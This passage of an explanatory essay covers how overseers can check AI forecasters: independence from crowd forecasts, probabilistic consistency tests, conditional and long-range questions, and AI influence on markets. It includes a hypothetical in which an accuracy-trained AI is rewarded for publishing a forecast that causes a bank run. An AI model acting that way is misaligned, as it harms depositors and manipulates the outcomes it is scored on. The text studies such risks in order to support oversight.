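An overseer can keep the check independent by controlling the order of the steps. She first fixes the wording of the question and the date of the forecast, and stores the crowd's forecast where the AI system can't reach it. The system then answers, several times if its answers vary, and she records each answer with its reasons and sources. She compares the answers with the crowd's forecast only after recording them. If she wants a blended forecast, she makes it last and stores it separately, so she can later score the AI system, the crowd and the blend against the outcome.

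Metaculus follows the first part of this procedure by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A system that can search the web may still find a market price that was left out of the prompt. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, and according to Good Judgment, the system cited Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities, in its explanations. The overseer has to block such pages and should also look for news articles that quote the odds.

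The size of a gap between two forecasts depends on the scale. Forecasts of 1% and 6% are five points apart, as are 48% and 53%, but the odds differ by a factor of more than six in the first pair and 1.2 in the second. Comparing log-odds makes disagreements about rare disasters easier to see, and those are often the ones that matter. The threshold for investigating a gap should be based on past gaps, because good forecasters can disagree a lot, as the AIA Forecaster and the market did on MarketLiquid.

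A large gap between the AI and the crowd can have a harmless cause. The crowd may not have reacted to the latest news, or the two may have read an ambiguous question differently. The crowd may also be wrong. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms, where forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias on some highly consequential subjects. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes that AI forecasters can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes overconfident.

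The overseer should also examine a random sample of questions where the crowd and the AI system gave similar forecasts. Both draw on much of the same news, so they can make the same errors, and she will miss these if she investigates only disagreements.

### Checking an AI forecaster against itself

Some tests need no crowd, because the laws of probability connect the answers to related questions. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 70% chance that a central bank cuts interest rates by June (A), a 60% chance that inflation falls below 3% (B), and a 20% chance of both. These can't all be right. A fails to happen 30% of the time and B fails 40% of the time, so at least one of them fails no more than 70% of the time, and both must happen at least 30% of the time. In general:

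P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

A trader could profit from the mistake by buying three contracts at the forecaster's own prices: 30 cents for "not A", 40 cents for "not B" and 20 cents for "A and B". The contracts cost 90 cents in total, and at least one must pay 100 cents, so she makes at least 10 cents.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure of inconsistency. They treat a forecaster's answers as the prices of an automated market and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If the forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is:

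−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

When p and q add up to 1, the roots are p and 1 − p and the profit is zero. Answers of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01, the researchers' threshold for a violation. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give 0.057, because an error near certainty changes the odds much more.

The researchers tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on ten such rules, and checked whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score, so a high positive number means consistency on that rule predicts accuracy well.

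| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within its limits | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within its limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations with Brier scores. The simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, had a correlation with the wrong sign on the news questions. These correlations come from a small number of forecasters and partly reflect that better models are better at most things. Error rates on an ordinary knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The correlations for the conditional rule are clearly higher than those, but the correlations for the ten rules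 together are only slightly higher.

Even OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke the rule about opposites in more than half of the cases. The models in this study are now old, and de Neufville writes that current systems understand that probabilities add up to 100%. If nearly every forecaster passes a test, overseers can't use it to compare them, so they will need harder combinations of questions.

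Consistency is also a poor target for training. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answers related questions and adjusts its answers until they are consistent. It became more consistent on the rules it used, but not reliably on the others, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the test of opposites perfectly, even though its answers contain no information. It fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, which is one reason to use several rules and keep some out of training.

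A consistency violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a forecaster can pass every consistency test and still be too optimistic about everything. Outcomes are still the better test when they arrive soon enough, and people no longer have to write the questions. The system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write varied questions and resolve them afterwards. An overseer can also have people check the AI forecaster's reasons, though the limits already described for judging long explanations apply.

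### Conditional and causal questions

Policymakers usually want to know what would happen if they did something. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens, and it is hard to check because the condition often isn't met. For example, a forecast of how a 20% tariff would affect prices can't be scored if nobody imposes the tariff.

AI forecasters may also be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on the conditional questions. The researchers he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, and they were preparing a new benchmark. Until that benchmark exists, matching human forecasters on ordinary questions is a weak reason to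 trust an AI system's conditional forecasts. The conditional rule in Paleka and colleagues' tests at least applies whether or not the condition comes true.

A good conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know about causes. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 40% if it is strong. A recession follows in 60% of weak economies and 20% of strong ones, whoever wins. The correct conditional forecasts are then a 47% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 30% if it loses. A voter might conclude that the opposition causes recessions, although in this example who wins has no effect on the chance of one.

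Alexander suggests adding more background facts to the condition. If the forecaster answers separately for weak and strong economies, the difference between the parties disappears. Ten yes-or-no background facts would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. He knows of one company that tries something like this, but no study that has tested it.

An election happens only once, so no outcome can settle the causal question itself, and a prediction market can't pay out on it. The Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can repeatedly reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. They can count how often each result follows and compare the counts with an AI system's causal forecasts. Skill at Freeciv may not carry over to economic policy, but a system that confuses causes with correlations in the game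 would probably do so outside it.

### Forecasts about the distant future

For decades, the overseer may have to rely on agreement between forecasters to check answers to long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* has a small example from July 2026. Alexander, the blog's author, asked about the chance that colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch answered 7%, Preseen's answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring about gross errors such as misreading the question, but it is much weaker evidence that 7% is about right, since all three may have relied on the same facts and the same habit of expecting little change.

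A shared habit of that kind has already caused errors in forecasts of AI progress. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September. One unlikely event proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a shared bias. An overseer who compared the AI forecasters with the superforecasters would not have detected such a bias, because the two groups agreed.

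The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted long-term dangers. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so their short-range accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for the end of the century.

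An overseer can test a long-range forecast before it resolves by tying it to earlier events. Suppose an AI system gives a 20% chance that a disease will disappear by 2050. It also gives a vaccine a 50% chance of passing its trial by 2030, and says the disease has a 40% chance of disappearing if the vaccine passes and 10% if it fails. Those last three answers imply a 25% chance that the disease will disappear (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%), which is inconsistent with the system's forecast of 20%. Once the system has corrected this, the overseer can check its forecast again in 2030, when it should move to 40% or 10%. If the forecast doesn't move, either the system's answers about the vaccine didn't reflect its actual estimates, or it has learned something else that it should be able to explain. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to develop a related method,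 called conditional trees, for finding useful questions about long-term risks from AI.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Comparing a forecast with the outcome is a fair test only if the forecast didn't affect the outcome. Harford doubts that this condition will hold once powerful companies run widely trusted forecasting systems. He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is "to make them be there".

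Some forecasts become wrong because people act on them. Suppose a hospital has a 60% chance of running out of beds if nobody warns it, and its preparations lower that chance by five points for every ten points of published risk. If an AI system publishes 60%, the true chance falls to 30%, and the system seems to have overestimated the risk. If it publishes 40%, the true chance is also 40%. To be accurate, the system has to predict how people will respond to its forecast.

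Self-fulfilling forecasts are more worrying. Suppose a trusted AI system publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If it publishes 5%, customers stay calm and a run happens 5% of the time. If it publishes 98%, they rush to withdraw their money and a run happens 98% of the time. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the 98% forecast has the better expected Brier score (0.020 versus 0.048, where lower is better). A developer who trained the system only for accuracy, and let it learn from the effects of its own published forecasts, would reward it for causing the run.

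This case is hypothetical, and a human forecaster with enough influence would have the same incentive. A crowd is little help as a check, since people who have read the forecast will expect a run too. For events that recur, such as shortages of hospital beds in different cities, an overseer could withhold a random half of the forecasts and see whether the events happen more or less often where the forecasts were published. For a single bank or election, the overseer can only ask the system for two forecasts, one assuming publication and one assuming secrecy, and treat a large difference as a warning.

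### When the human forecast is partly machine-made

AI systems can also influence the crowd forecasts used to check them, by trading on the markets or advising human forecasters.

There is some evidence that AI already contributes to both human forecasts and market trading. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters use AI to find information and to supplement their own analysis. Good Judgment uses it for tasks from generating questions to writing reports, with people involved throughout. The founder of one company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that rivals with similar systems were now competing for the same profits. Alexander believes him, but this is a founder's account of his own product. None of these sources measures what share of trades or human forecasts depends on AI, so they don't show how far market prices still represent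 human judgment.

A market price and an AI forecast can hide a disagreement even if they influence each other only moderately. Suppose people would forecast 30% on their own and an AI system would forecast 50%. Because of AI traders and people who consult AI, the market price is the average of the people's 30% and the AI system's current forecast. The AI system, in turn, averages its own 50% with the price. If each keeps adjusting to the other, the price settles at about 37% and the AI forecast at about 43%. The gap has fallen from 20 points to less than seven, although neither side has learned anything about the event.

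Alexander also expects hundreds of AI agents to bet on every question and bring the error down to the lowest level possible. That is conjecture, and the theory of correlated errors is a reason to doubt it. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of agents is worth less than two independent agents. Agents that run on the same few language models and read the same news could easily have errors that correlated. Metaculus's results offer a little evidence about the effect of adding more bots. In summer 2026 the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, and all 274 together scored −12.08. Most of that drop probably comes from adding weaker bots, which a real market would handle better because bad traders run out of money.

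An overseer who wants a human check will therefore have to keep some human forecasts independent of AI. She could pay a panel to forecast a random sample of questions without AI help or market prices, and record what each person consulted. The panel would often be less accurate than people with AI tools, but its errors would be less likely to match the AI system's. It would also keep some people in practice, which matters because people who stop forecasting for themselves will be poor at checking an AI's forecasts. Harford compares asking an AI for a forecast to having it write an essay, because in both cases the person misses the thinking.

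### Should an AI forecaster start from the crowd?

The strongest argument for anchoring an AI forecaster to the crowd is accuracy. Showing models the crowd's price usually improved their forecasts in the benchmark experiments, and including the price takes almost no work. Combining the AI's forecast with the crowd's helps even when the two are equally accurate. By the blending formula, averaging two such forecasters who disagree as much as those on MarketLiquid lowers the Brier score by 0.011, a useful gain. An anchor also limits the damage when an AI system misreads a question that thousands of traders have understood.

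But a system anchored to market prices also copies the market's mistakes. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards a halt in the central bank's interest rate rises. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right, whereas a system tied to those prices would have moved with them. In the *Financial Times* test, the AI system did no better than the market. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat both before the rate cut of September 2025, putting its probability at 100% while the market stood in the low 90s. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the difference between 100% and 92% on a single event changes the Brier score by only 0.006, and a forecaster who often says 100% will eventually be wrong and be penalised for it. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in how these comparisons turn out,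 as does Preseen, the company de Neufville works with.

The two sides are partly discussing different uses of a forecast. A person deciding whether to postpone a trip because of a possible strike wants the most accurate number, which will often be the blend. An overseer deciding whether to trust the AI system on questions that have no market needs to know what it would have answered alone. The system can provide both numbers by answering once without the crowd's forecast and once with it. In July 2026, one forecast from FutureSearch cost Alexander $8 and took five minutes, while he estimates that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take several weeks. Running the system twice is much cheaper than hiring such a team, so the overseer should reserve human forecasters for the random sample and the largest gaps.
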